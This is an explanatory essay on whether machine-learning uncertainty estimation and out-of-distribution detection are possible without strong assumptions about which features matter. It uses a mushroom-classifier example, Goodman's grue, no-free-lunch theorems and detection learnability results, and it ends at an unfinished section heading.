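# Is uncertainty estimation impossible without strong assumptions about which features matter?

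## What does the claim say, and what would count as estimating uncertainty?

Uncertainty estimation is the part of machine learning concerned with how likely a system is to be wrong about a given input. A system that learns from examples will return an answer for almost any input, including one unlike any of its examples, and the user can't recognize such cases from the answer alone. An uncertainty estimate is a second output that should help the user recognize them. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe the goal as systems that "know what they don't know".

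A sceptical position holds that no method can reach this goal in general. A new input may differ from past ones in some feature, and the past data may be unable to show whether that feature matters. If so, no calculation on the past data can determine how far to trust the answer for the new input. The closest thing to a standard statement of this position is a remark in *Unified Uncertainty Calibration* (2023), a paper that mostly proposes a better way of combining uncertainty estimates. In the closing discussion, Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz observe that any learning system misses most features, "suggesting the impossibility of uncertainty estimation without strong assumptions". They offer no proof, and the rest of the argument has to come from other work in machine learning, philosophy and AI safety.

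### A classifier for mushrooms

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of labels. Suppose a team building one to label mushrooms as poisonous or edible from photographs takes pictures of a few thousand mushrooms in one pine forest, and a laboratory tests each mushroom for poison. The photographs and their labels are the training data. Every poisonous mushroom there is red and spotted, and every edible one is brown and plain. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its labels match the laboratory's, and it makes no mistakes on new photographs from the same forest.

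A feature is any property of an input that a prediction could depend on, whether or not the system records or represents it. In the mushroom example, features include the colour of the cap, the spots, the gills, the trees overhead and the chemistry of the flesh. A feature is relevant if the correct answer depends on it. It is spurious if it is correlated with the correct answer in the training data but the answer does not depend on it. We cannot tell from the photographs whether colour is relevant or spurious, because the red pigment may itself be toxic, or the poisonous mushrooms in this forest may merely happen to be red. A modern neural network computes a representation from the pixels, which is an internal description of the photograph on which it bases its output. A feature can be visible in the photograph but missing from the representation.

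Distribution shift is a difference between the process that produced the training data and the one that produces new inputs. With $x$ for an input and $y$ for its correct label, this means that

$$P_{\text{train}}(x, y) \neq P_{\text{new}}(x, y).$$

Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car that was trained on the roads of San Francisco and then has to drive through a snowy Boston winter. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different process than the training data. Engineers who know that the car is going to Boston can prepare for snow, and Rudner and Toner regard such foreseeable shifts as fairly manageable. The sceptical position is about shifts that nobody foresaw.

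### What an estimate has to do

The usual standard for an uncertainty estimate is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Rudner and Toner give the example of a system that reads eye scans for retinal disease. If the system is calibrated, eight in ten of the scans it gives an 80% chance of disease should turn out to show disease. A doctor can then respond differently to a 0.1% chance and a 30% chance, even though the system would label neither patient as likely ill. Calibration describes a set of predictions rather than a single one, so it depends on the population of inputs, and a classifier that is calibrated on the pine forest may not be calibrated anywhere else.

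There are two sources of uncertainty to estimate. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the outcome and remains even when the right rule is known, as with the toss of a fair coin. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right rule, and more data could reduce it. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz illustrate the difference with a classifier for cows and camels. A picture of one of the two animals that is too blurry to tell which should raise the aleatoric uncertainty, and a picture of a screwdriver should raise the epistemic. They attach the two terms to the two factors of

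$$p(x, y) = p(y \mid x)\, p(x),$$

with the aleatoric part in $p(y \mid x)$, the spread of labels for a given input, and the epistemic part in $p(x)$, how common such inputs were in training. The second identification is a convenience. It replaces ignorance of the rule with strangeness of the input, and the two can come apart, since a photograph may be strange in a way that has no bearing on poison, or entirely ordinary when the rule has changed.

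Engineers measure epistemic uncertainty indirectly. Some train several models on the same task, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement among them as uncertainty. Others measure how far a new input's representation lies from those of the training examples. Researchers often grade these methods by AUROC, the chance that a method gives a random out-of-distribution (OOD) input a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

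People want uncertainty estimates mainly so that a system can abstain, either by declining to answer or by passing the case to a person. Usually, the system abstains when its epistemic uncertainty is above a threshold and classifies as usual otherwise. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz describe a common choice of threshold, which makes the system abstain on the strangest 5% of familiar inputs and on anything stranger. For a mushroom picker, abstaining means showing the mushroom to an expert. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, argues that AI agents should likewise ask for help only when they are uncertain, because one person could then oversee many agents.

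AI safety researchers have raised the problem since at least 2016. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda, called for models that often perform well on a new distribution and can detect when they are performing badly, so that they can act conservatively or consult a human. One of its examples is an agent that overloads a power grid because it confidently but wrongly infers that a region is short of electricity. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) listed nearly the same problem first among their eight research topics, calling it inductive ambiguity identification.

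### Four kinds of unknown feature

Suppose first that a picker brings in a red mushroom without spots. In the pine forest, redness and spots always went together, so the rules "red ones are poisonous" and "spotted ones are poisonous" fit the training data equally well, but they give different answers for this mushroom. The classifier has seen red mushrooms and mushrooms without spots, but never a mushroom that was both. *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) gives a similar example with coloured digits, where whether the task is to tell 0 from 1 or red from blue cannot be determined from the training data alone. Plaut describes the same problem in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When experimenters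 moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the right wall.

The next mushrooms grew under oaks. Every training photograph was taken under pines, so this feature never varied and the data cannot show whether the surrounding trees matter. Plaut imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered worktop and then finds a vase there. Its training is consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral.

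*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) gives a similar example with numbers. An input has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the label depends only on the sign of $x_1$, apart from a little noise. In the new input (1, 1000), $x_2$ is a thousand standard deviations from the mean, but $x_2$ made no difference to the label over the range where the data lie. The data do not determine whether a detector should flag this input. A classifier that flagged every novelty would abstain every time, because every photograph is new in some respect, if only in the arrangement of the pine needles.

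The difficulty with the gills lies in the network. The gill pattern shows clearly in many of the photographs, but colour was enough to get every training label right, so the network did not need to keep track of gills. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about a classifier that has learned only to tell cars from trucks. It may confidently label a dog as a truck, because its task never required the features that set dogs apart. If a plain brown mushroom turns up with gills unlike any in the forest, the network may give it the same representation as an ordinary edible one, and any uncertainty estimate computed from that representation will also be the same. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz call such patterns unknown unknowns, and compare them to a 1970 experiment in which kittens raised among vertical stripes could not react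 to horizontal ones later in life. They also think some blindness is unavoidable, since a system that attended to every pattern would never reach a decision. The photographs don't determine which patterns a network drops, though, and a network trained differently might have kept the gills.

Finally, a toxin may leave no trace in the input. A plain brown mushroom from the next valley contains a poison that no camera can detect, and its photograph could pass for one from the pine forest. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, gives an extreme example. Suppose all cats now count as dogs and all dogs as cats, while the pictures stay the same. Then $p(x)$ has not changed, but every old label is wrong, and nobody could detect the change from the pictures alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws the general lesson that familiar-looking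 inputs do not guarantee familiar conditions for prediction.

An invisible cause doesn't harm calibration as long as its frequency stays the same. If one brown mushroom in fifty had carried the toxin in the pine forest too, the laboratory would have found it, and the classifier could have reported a 2% risk for brown mushrooms. That risk is aleatoric when judged from photographs. The estimate fails when the rate changes. Statisticians call a change in the inputs covariate shift if the rule from input to label stays the same. Plain red caps, oak woods and odd gills can all be covariate shift, since one fixed rule from photograph to poison might cover them, but the toxin changes the rule.

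### Valid and informative

An uncertainty estimate is valid if its stated error rate holds, and informative if it rules something out. A valid estimate is always available. For example, a classifier could label every photograph of a mushroom "poisonous or edible" and state an error rate of zero. That estimate would be valid wherever the mushrooms grow, but useless because it rules nothing out. So uncertainty estimation is possible without strong assumptions if the estimate only has to be valid, but it may be impossible if the estimate must also be informative.

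An estimate of fifty-fifty can be badly calibrated, even though it looks safe. It implies that half of such mushrooms are poisonous, but nine in ten of those under the oaks might be. Only an estimate that leaves open every possibility, including every possible frequency, is valid whatever the world is like.

With these two terms the argument can be stated in steps.

1. A new input can differ from the training examples in a feature whose bearing on the answer the training data do not reveal.
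2. In that case at least two rules fit the training data equally well, and they give different answers for the new input.
3. A system that has only the training data and the input will compute the same estimate whichever rule is true.
4. An estimate that leaves both answers open is valid, but it is not informative.
5. An estimate that rules out one answer and states a low error rate is informative, but over a run of such inputs its error rate holds under one rule and fails under the other.
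6. Therefore no estimate for such inputs can be informative and also guaranteed valid unless the system has an inductive assumption, a belief, not derived from the data, about how unseen cases relate to seen ones.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which the no-free-lunch theorems express in one mathematical form. The premise can hold even if one rule is more plausible than the other. A botanist might think colour is much more likely than spots to indicate poison, but she would be drawing on her knowledge of other mushrooms, which is an inductive assumption relative to these photographs.

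The conclusion is also weaker than the remark that inspired it, because it requires only some assumption, whereas Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz spoke of strong ones. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) explains why the strength of an assumption matters. An assumption can be so strong that real problems do not satisfy it even roughly, or so weak that it does not help a method. The paper is about the harder task of answering correctly under shift, which it calls "unsolvable without assumptions on the task at hand", but the same trade-off applies to a system that only has to detect when it might be wrong.

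### A weak version and a strong one

"Impossible" can mean two things here. The weak version says that no method works for every possible shift. The swapped cats and dogs show this for any method that gives informative answers, and Dive into Deep Learning states the parallel result that nobody can learn a robust classifier without some assumption about how the old and new distributions relate. The strong version says that no useful estimate is available in practice. A contrived shift can't establish this, because the answer depends on which shifts occur and how often existing methods miss them. The same textbook adds that shifts as extreme as a sudden change of task are rare.

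One can accept the first and reject the second. Rudner and Toner write that mathematical guarantees currently need unrealistic assumptions, but also that methods designed for the purpose improve uncertainty estimates in most settings. Li and colleagues consider existing detectors misconceived, yet they deny that the task itself is fundamentally difficult. They argue that a dog is plainly distinguishable from cars and trucks, and that nothing required the classifier to learn the difference. That reply works for the dog and the gills but not for the toxin. For the red mushroom without spots, the classifier would need some basis from outside the photographs for giving one feature more weight than the other.

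## Why can past observations not say which features matter?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the classic argument for thinking that even a cleverer analysis of the photographs would not find such a basis in them. He was writing about inductive reasoning in general, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954), and his example concerns emeralds.

### Green and grue

Suppose every emerald examined so far is green. This seems to support the prediction that the next one will be green too. Goodman defined the predicate "grue" using a fixed time $t$, say midnight tonight. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examined it before $t$, or if it is blue and nobody did. Every emerald examined so far is therefore grue as well as green. The observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two rules predict different colours for an emerald first examined tomorrow.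 The grue rule only requires that emeralds examined before $t$ are green and the rest are blue, so no stone has to change colour at midnight.

Nobody believes the grue rule, but Goodman wanted to know what makes it worse than the green rule. He argued that we can't reject "grue" as artificial just because its definition mentions a time, since whether a definition does so depends on which words we start with. Let "bleen" apply to things examined before $t$ if they are blue, and to all other things if they are green. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a time to define "green", as "grue if examined before $t$, and otherwise bleen". Each vocabulary can define the other in the same way, so logical form gives no reason to prefer ours.

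The pine forest allows a similar rule, that red mushrooms are poisonous under pines and brown ones are poisonous everywhere else. This rule gets every training label right but reverses every answer under the oaks. The type of tree has the same role here as the date in the emerald example, except that the team could photograph mushrooms under oaks and add them to the training data, while it can't collect future observations in advance.

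So even a new mushroom from the same pine forest differs from the training examples in its date, and those examples can't show whether the date matters to the answer. The first premise of the sceptical argument is then true of every input, which makes the argument look too strong. If it counts against confidence about mushrooms under oaks, it also counts against confidence about tomorrow's mushrooms under pines, where the classifier has made no mistakes. Engineers treat the date as irrelevant by assuming that new inputs come from the same process as the training data. That is also an inductive assumption, although few people would call it a strong one. It fails for OOD inputs, and the disagreement is over what could replace it.

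### Counting similarities

A detector of unfamiliar inputs also faces Goodman's problem. It doesn't have to know whether colour or spots indicate poison, but it does have to judge whether a new mushroom is unlike the old ones, and that judgment depends on which features matter. The physicist Satosi Watanabe showed in *Knowing and Guessing* (1969) that if no feature counts for more than another, any two distinct objects are equally similar. This result is called the ugly duckling theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because it implies that a duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

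The proof counts the predicates shared by any two of four distinguishable mushrooms, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and uses that count to measure their similarity. A predicate here is a way of dividing the four into those it applies to and those it doesn't, so two words that pick out the same mushrooms count as one predicate. Each predicate either applies or doesn't apply to each mushroom, so there are $2^4 = 16$ predicates. A predicate that applies to both $a$ and $b$ may or may not apply to $c$ and to $d$, so $a$ and $b$ share $2^2 = 4$ predicates. By the same reasoning, 4 predicates apply to neither $a$ nor $b$. The two mushrooms therefore agree on 8 predicates and differ on the other 8.

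This count is the same for any two objects. Even if $a$ and $b$ were near-identical red caps from under the same tree and $d$ were brown with strange gills, $a$ would share 4 predicates with $d$ and agree with it on 8, as it does with $b$. With $n$ objects, any two share $2^{n-2}$ of the $2^n$ predicates and agree on $2^{n-1}$.

One can object that most of these predicates are contrived. Judged only by colour and spots, a red spotted mushroom is more like a red plain one than like a brown plain one. But suppose we add a third feature, "matching", which a mushroom has if it is both red and spotted or neither.

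| Mushroom | Red | Spotted | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, spotted | yes | yes | yes |
| Red, plain | yes | no | no |
| Brown, spotted | no | yes | no |
| Brown, plain | no | no | yes |

Now any two rows differ in exactly two columns, so each mushroom is equally similar to all the others. "Matching" is defined in terms of "red" and "spotted", but someone who started from "red" and "matching" would have to define "spotted" the same way, as being both red and matching or neither. Green and grue are symmetric in the same way. Watanabe's *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) treats the grue emerald and the ugly duckling as cases of one general theorem.

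The third column matters for the red mushroom without spots. Every mushroom in the training data was either red and spotted or brown and plain, so all of them matched. A detector that checks colour and spots separately finds nothing unusual about the new mushroom, since red mushrooms and plain mushrooms were both common in the forest, but a detector that checks for matching finds a value that never occurred. The two detectors disagree even though the photographs are consistent with either choice of features.

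Detectors in practice usually measure a distance rather than count predicates, but the distance needs weights as well. A simple version is

$$d(x, x')^2 = \sum_j w_j\,(x_j - x'_j)^2,$$

where $x_j$ and $x'_j$ are the values of feature $j$ in two inputs and $w_j$ is the weight of that feature. The input (1, 1000) from the earlier example is extremely far from the training data if $x_2$ has the same weight as $x_1$, and perfectly ordinary if $x_2$ has weight zero. Dividing each feature by its spread in the training data looks like a way of letting the data set the weights. It amounts to assuming that a feature matters in proportion to how unusual its value is, which is false of $x_2$.

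Including more features and hoping that the important ones dominate doesn't help, because two things have endlessly many similarities and differences. For example, the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin pointed out in 1985 that plums and lawnmowers both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, less than 10,001 kilograms, and so on.

Detectors can still work, because the theorem gives every predicate the same weight and no working detector does that. A network's representation gives some features more weight than others, and a detector built on it can do very well if new inputs happen to differ in those features. The theorem implies only that calling an input "unlike the training data" already assumes a weighting of features. The detector can't have derived that weighting from a neutral measure of likeness, because no such measure exists.

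### Averaging over every labelling

Goodman's and Watanabe's arguments don't show how often a system that picks the wrong features will be mistaken. The no-free-lunch theorems from the 1990s give a figure for the case where every problem is equally likely. In that case, all learning algorithms perform equally well (Wolpert, 2020, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*).

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with bowls of oatmeal, but the same argument applies to mushrooms. If three yes-or-no features, such as colour, spots and gills, determine whether a mushroom is poisonous, there are $2^3 = 8$ kinds of mushroom. If the training data cover six of them, there are four ways to label the other two. Any classifier the algorithm produces gets both unseen kinds right under one labelling, one kind right under two labellings,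 and neither right under the fourth. Averaged over the four labellings, its error on the unseen kinds is 1/2, the same as that of an algorithm that ignores the training data.

In general, let $f$ be the true labelling, $S$ the training sample, $A(S)$ the classifier that algorithm $A$ produces from it, and $L_{\bar S}$ the share of errors on inputs outside the sample. If $f$ is equally likely to be any of the possible labellings, written $f \sim \mathcal{U}$, then

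$$\mathbb{E}_{f \sim \mathcal{U}}\left[L_{\bar S}(A(S))\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

for every algorithm $A$. This includes perverse ones. Cross-validation is the standard practice of trying several methods on data held back from training and keeping the one that does best. Wolpert compares it with "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the one that does worst, and the theorem gives both the same average score on unseen inputs.

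Now suppose the classifier gives every label 90% confidence. Each label is correct under half of the labellings, so averaged over all of them, only 50% of its labels are correct. With ten unseen kinds there are 1,024 labellings. The classifier gets at least nine kinds right in just 11 of them, and at least nine wrong in another 11. These numbers are the same however much training data there was and however closely the ten kinds resemble the training examples.

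Under equal weighting, a classifier that gives every unseen mushroom a 50% chance of being poisonous is calibrated on average, though not in every forest. Whether it scores better than other estimates depends on the scoring rule. Sterkenburg and Grünwald consider a rule in which the penalty for a stated probability $p$ is $1 - p$ if the event happens and $p$ if it doesn't, so the expected penalty is 1/2 for every $p$. If the penalty is the squared error instead, it is always 0.25 for a stated 50%, but averages $(0.1^2 + 0.9^2)/2 = 0.41$ for a stated 90%. So equal weighting doesn't really make uncertainty estimation impossible, but the right estimate is 50% for every unseen mushroom, which doesn't help a picker tell which ones are poisonous.

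### Is equal weighting neutral?

All of these numbers depend on counting every labelling equally, an assumption that critics objected to almost immediately. Rao and colleagues (1995), in an analysis that Sterkenburg and Grünwald endorse, wrote that it defines "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". If every labelling is equally likely, each mushroom's label is an independent coin toss, and the laboratory could test a million mushrooms without learning anything about the next. That is why, under the theorem's assumption, no algorithm learns better than another.

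Equal weighting of labellings isn't even the only assumption that sounds impartial. Laplace's rule of succession, which is much older, treats every proportion of edible mushrooms as equally likely beforehand. After $n$ tests of which $s$ came out edible, it gives the next mushroom a chance of

$$\frac{s + 1}{n + 2}$$

of being edible. After ten brown mushrooms, all edible, that is 11/12, or about 92%, whereas the count of labellings still gives 50%. Both start from a claim to know nothing, and they disagree because they are indifferent between different things. Laplace's rule also leaves Goodman's problem where it was. A person who uses it still has to decide whether a brown mushroom under an oak belongs in the same count as the ten under pines.

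Wolpert describes the uniform distribution as a tool for proving other results, not as a claim that the world is uniformly random. He says that an algorithm performs well to the extent that it is "aligned" with the distribution of problems it meets. Pointing out that this distribution isn't uniform doesn't show which algorithm is aligned with it. He adds a further theorem that averages over the possible distributions. If one algorithm beats another under some of them, it loses correspondingly under the rest. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this theorem has the same difficulty as the original argument, because someone now has to justify giving every distribution equal weight. They think the burden of proof is on Wolpert and that he has not met it.

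I think the critics are right about the numbers, but this does little to weaken the sceptical position, which doesn't depend on them.

 

Sterkenburg and Grünwald put forward a weaker theorem that involves no averaging: for any algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such algorithm does well. This is enough for the sceptical argument, which requires only two rules that fit the data and disagree about the new input. But the theorem does not establish how often such failures occur. Nobody can infer from these theorems that predictions made with 90% confidence on unfamiliar inputs are right half the time in practice, so they support only the weak version of the claim. OOD detection has its own no-free-lunch theorem, with different premises.

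### Where a weighting could come from

Goodman's own solution was to compare how often people have used each predicate to make predictions. They have used "green" in a great many predictions and "grue" in hardly any, so he called "green" better entrenched. When two conflicting rules fit the observations equally well, he argued, we should prefer the one with the better entrenched predicates. This describes our habits accurately, but a long record of use is not obviously a reason to expect the next prediction to come true. The test also excludes only absurd predicates like "grue". It doesn't answer the mushroom picker's question, because "red", "spotted" and "grows under oaks" are all well entrenched.

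W. V. Quine's essay *Natural Kinds* (1969) argues that people are born with a sense of which things are similar, and that nobody could learn anything without one. Quine used natural selection to explain why this sense works as well as it does, since animals that generalized along the wrong features tended to die before reproducing. He thought the sense was imperfect. Colour, for example, is prominent in human perception but matters little in physics, and science progresses partly by replacing inborn similarities with better ones. His explanation is itself an inductive argument from the past, as he knew, and it covers only environments like those in which the selection took place. Natural selection has not shaped classifiers in this way, although it has shaped the people who design and train them.

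For learning algorithms, Sterkenburg and Grünwald propose that the weighting is an input. On their account the no-free-lunch theorems treat an algorithm as a function of the data alone, whereas many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model, meaning a set of candidate rules or probability distributions that the user supplies. Their main example is empirical risk minimization, which returns whichever rule in a set $\mathcal{F}$ makes the fewest errors on the training data. If the training examples are independent draws from one source and $\mathcal{F}$ is finite, the expected error of the returned rule on new draws from that source exceeds the error of the best rule in $\mathcal{F}$ by at most

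$$\sqrt{\frac{\log |\mathcal{F}|}{2n}},$$

where $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of rules and $n$ the number of examples. With 5,000 mushrooms and a thousand candidate rules, this comes to about 2.6 percentage points, and with a million rules to about 3.7. The opposite method, which returns the rule with the most training errors, ends up equally close to the worst rule in the set. So there is a good reason to prefer one algorithm to the other, relative to $\mathcal{F}$.

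This guarantee doesn't help with the red mushroom without spots. The colour rule and the spots rule tie on the training data, and the method breaks ties arbitrarily. Either choice satisfies the guarantee, which covers only new mushrooms from the same source, but the choice determines how the classifier labels this one. The team could break the tie by removing every rule about spots from $\mathcal{F}$, but the guarantee would hold equally well if they removed every rule about colour instead. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) makes the general point that an algorithm can be justified relative to a model, although no model has an absolute justification.

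Researchers often define epistemic uncertainty as the distance between what a system has learned and the process that generated the data. Verma, in *A Relativistic Perspective of Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, objects that measuring a distance to the truth requires knowing the truth, and that anyone who knew it would simply state it. But a pollster can bound the distance between a sample average and the true average without knowing the true one, provided they assume that the sample was random. Verma would rather represent epistemic uncertainty as the range of possibilities that one's knowledge leaves open. For the red mushroom without spots, that range includes both answers.

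The assumption a system needs may be specific to its problem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argued that David Hume made a logical error in his argument against induction. Hume held that all inductive reasoning relies on the principle that nature is uniform, and that any attempt to support this principle from experience is circular. Sober replied that every inductive inference needs some assumption, but not necessarily the same one. It may be enough for the mushroom team to believe that the red pigment is the poison, which a chemist can test. The team doesn't have to believe that nature is uniform in general.

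The chemist's test relies on further assumptions, and those rely on others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that this threatens an endless regress, though the problem soon stops being specific to machine learning and becomes the ordinary problem of induction. The regress is a weaker objection to uncertainty estimates than it seems. The chemistry lacks an ultimate foundation too, so someone who accepts it can hardly reject an uncertainty estimate based on it merely for lacking one.

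Neural networks are a harder case because the user never writes down a list of candidate rules to inspect and defend. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that it is contentious whether method and model can be cleanly separated for networks. The features a network tends to rely on depend jointly on its architecture, training data and training procedure. Some researchers argue that networks tend to learn simple rules and that the world tends to follow simple rules too. This would fit networks to the world, as natural selection did for Quine's animals. A team that wants to know whether its network relies on colour or on spots still has to test it on mushrooms that have one without the other.

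## What has been proved impossible?

A test like that requires labels, and each label requires a laboratory analysis. Photographs are much easier to collect. In a new forest, the team can photograph thousands of mushrooms in a day, and it may hope to estimate from the pictures alone how often its classifier is wrong about them. The no-free-lunch theorems don't settle whether this can work, because they concern a learner's answers rather than its estimate of its own errors. More recent theorems cover such estimates.

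### Error rates from unlabelled photographs

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that the new photographs are not enough unless the team also assumes something about how the two forests differ. In the proof, the team knows the old distribution $p_s(x, y)$ exactly, as it would after testing an unlimited number of old mushrooms. It also knows $p_t(x)$, the frequency of every kind of photograph in the new forest. It lacks only $p_t(y \mid x)$, the chance that a new mushroom with a given photograph is poisonous.

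Two assumptions commonly fill this gap. Under covariate shift, the probability of each label given the input stays the same, $p_t(y \mid x) = p_s(y \mid x)$, so a red mushroom is as likely to be poisonous as before. Under label shift, the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, $p_t(x \mid y) = p_s(x \mid y)$, so poisonous mushrooms look as they did before, although there may be more of them. An epidemic is a typical label shift, because more patients have the disease but it causes the same symptoms.

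These assumptions can imply very different error rates for the same photographs. Suppose colour is a weaker guide than it was in the pine forest. Half of the old mushrooms are poisonous, and 90% of the poisonous ones and 30% of the edible ones are red. The classifier calls red mushrooms poisonous and brown ones edible, so it misclassifies 20% of the old mushrooms. In a basket from the new forest, 84% of the mushrooms are red. The table gives the numbers per 100 mushrooms.

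| | Red, poisonous | Red, edible | Brown, poisonous | Brown, edible | Classifier's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old forest | 45 | 15 | 5 | 35 | 20 |
| New basket, covariate shift | 63 | 21 | 2 | 14 | 23 |
| New basket, label shift | 81 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 12 |

Under covariate shift, a quarter of the red mushrooms are still edible and an eighth of the brown ones are still poisonous, so the classifier makes 21 + 2 = 23 errors. Under label shift, the basket can be 84% red only if 90% of it is poisonous, since $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.84$. The classifier misses 9 of the 90 poisonous mushrooms and rejects 3 of the 10 edible ones, for a total of 12 errors. Both baskets contain 84 red mushrooms and 16 brown ones, so more photographs would not help the team tell which shift occurred.

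The label-shift basket has fewer errors but is more dangerous for a picker, who eats only the brown mushrooms because the classifier calls them edible. Of the 16 brown mushrooms, 9 are poisonous under label shift, compared with 2 under covariate shift. A classifier calibrated on the old forest would report a 12.5% risk for a brown mushroom in either case, although the true figure under label shift is 56%. If the team makes neither assumption, the photographs are compatible with any error rate from 0 to 100%, since all the red mushrooms in the basket might be edible and all the brown ones poisonous.

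The general theorem is that, for arbitrary classifiers, the team can determine the new error rate if and only if its assumptions, together with $p_s(x, y)$ and $p_t(x)$, leave just one possible $p_t(y \mid x)$. If only one is left, the team can calculate the error rate from it. If two are left and they give different label probabilities for some of the new photographs, a classifier could assign each of those photographs a label that is less likely under the first than under the second. This classifier would make more errors if the first were true, but the team would have the same information in both cases, so no estimate could be right in both.

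The proof picks a classifier whose error rate differs between the two rules, but some classifiers would have the same error rate under both. For example, a program that labelled mushrooms by tossing a coin would be wrong half the time in any forest. In general, though, Garg and colleagues conclude that finding a classifier's accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible classifier, even though it might seem much easier. Their result also concerns only the average over a basket. An informative guarantee for each photograph needs further assumptions, even if the forest never changes.

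Covariate shift is also not enough for the unfamiliar mushrooms in the earlier examples. The team estimates the new error rate under this assumption by weighting each old mushroom by $p_t(x)/p_s(x)$, so that kinds of photograph that have become more common count for more. The ratio is undefined for a photograph that could not have occurred in the old forest, so Garg and colleagues require that every new input could also have occurred in training. Mushrooms under oaks do not meet this requirement.

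They also describe a weaker requirement. Suppose a summary $h(x)$ of each photograph contains everything relevant to the label. Then the team can make the estimate as long as the values of $h(x)$ have occurred before and the rule from $h(x)$ to the label stays the same. If $h(x)$ is the colour of the cap, the team can include the mushrooms under oaks, because it has assumed that the trees don't matter.

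### Recognizing unfamiliar inputs

A system that abstains doesn't need to know its error rate if it can recognize inputs from elsewhere and pass them to an expert. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied when an algorithm can learn to do this from familiar inputs alone. In their setting, all the training data come from one distribution, and an unknown share $\alpha$ of the later inputs comes from another. A detector $h$ either accepts an input as familiar or flags it. Leaving aside mistakes between the familiar classes, its error rate, or risk, is

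$$R_\alpha(h) = (1 - \alpha)\,R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R_{\text{out}}(h),$$

where $R_{\text{in}}(h)$ is the share of familiar inputs that it flags and $R_{\text{out}}(h)$ the share of foreign inputs that it accepts. Detection is learnable if some algorithm gets as close as we like to the lowest risk that any available detector could achieve, given enough familiar examples. The algorithm has to do this for every pair of familiar and foreign distributions that we regard as possible.

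Fang and colleagues showed that detection is learnable only if, for each such pair and every $\alpha$,

$$\inf_h R_\alpha(h) = (1 - \alpha)\inf_h R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R_{\text{out}}(h),$$

where $\inf$ stands for the lowest value that the available detectors can reach or approach. The right-hand side is the risk we would get by using the best detector for familiar inputs on those, and the best detector for foreign inputs on the others. The condition requires a single detector to do as well as this pair. It is necessary because the training data are the same whatever $\alpha$ is, so the algorithm has to settle on one detector that is nearly the best for every $\alpha$.

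The condition fails if familiar and foreign inputs overlap. For example, suppose that plain brown mushrooms make up 40% of the photographs from the pine forest and 50% of those from the next valley, and that every other photograph shows where it was taken. A detector that flags nothing has $R_{\text{in}} = 0$ and one that flags everything has $R_{\text{out}} = 0$, so the right-hand side is zero. But a single detector must either flag the plain brown mushrooms or accept them. If half of all inputs come from the next valley, the error rate is 20% if it flags them and 25% if it accepts them. If only a tenth do, the rates are 36% and 5%. The better choice depends on $\alpha$, and the training photographs contain no information about $\alpha$. Detection is therefore not learnable if every pair of distributions is possible, unless all the available detectors flag exactly the same inputs.

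This theorem is not very surprising, because overlap is the case of the invisible toxin. Fang and colleagues proved that learning can also fail without overlap, when foreign mushrooms always look different in some way. In ordinary classification, an algorithm can learn if its set of candidate rules has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Neural networks of a fixed size normally have a finite VC dimension. For OOD detection without overlap, however, a finite VC dimension rules out learning if there is no limit to how many inputs a detector can accept and every input is flagged by at least one detector. They also proved similar theorems for AUROC, which doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

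They found that learning is possible in several cases, including when the number of possible inputs is finite, as it is for digital photographs. This result is of limited help because even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels can take about $10^{7398}$ different values. If we assume only that familiar and foreign photographs don't overlap, any photograph missing from the training data might be foreign, so a detector can safely accept only exact repeats. It would have to abstain on almost everything until it had seen most of the photographs that the forest can produce.

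Learning is also possible if there is a gap of at least some fixed size between familiar and foreign inputs, as there might be between photographs of animals and handwritten digits. Fang and colleagues call this far-OOD detection. They describe the theory of near-OOD detection, where the foreign inputs resemble the familiar ones and may overlap with them, as an open question. They also give an exact condition for learning when there are finitely many possible familiar distributions and the inputs are bounded. For each familiar distribution, there must be one detector that is nearly the best on familiar inputs and also nearly the best against every foreign distribution that might accompany them. They conclude that we shouldn't expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

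### How much has to be assumed?

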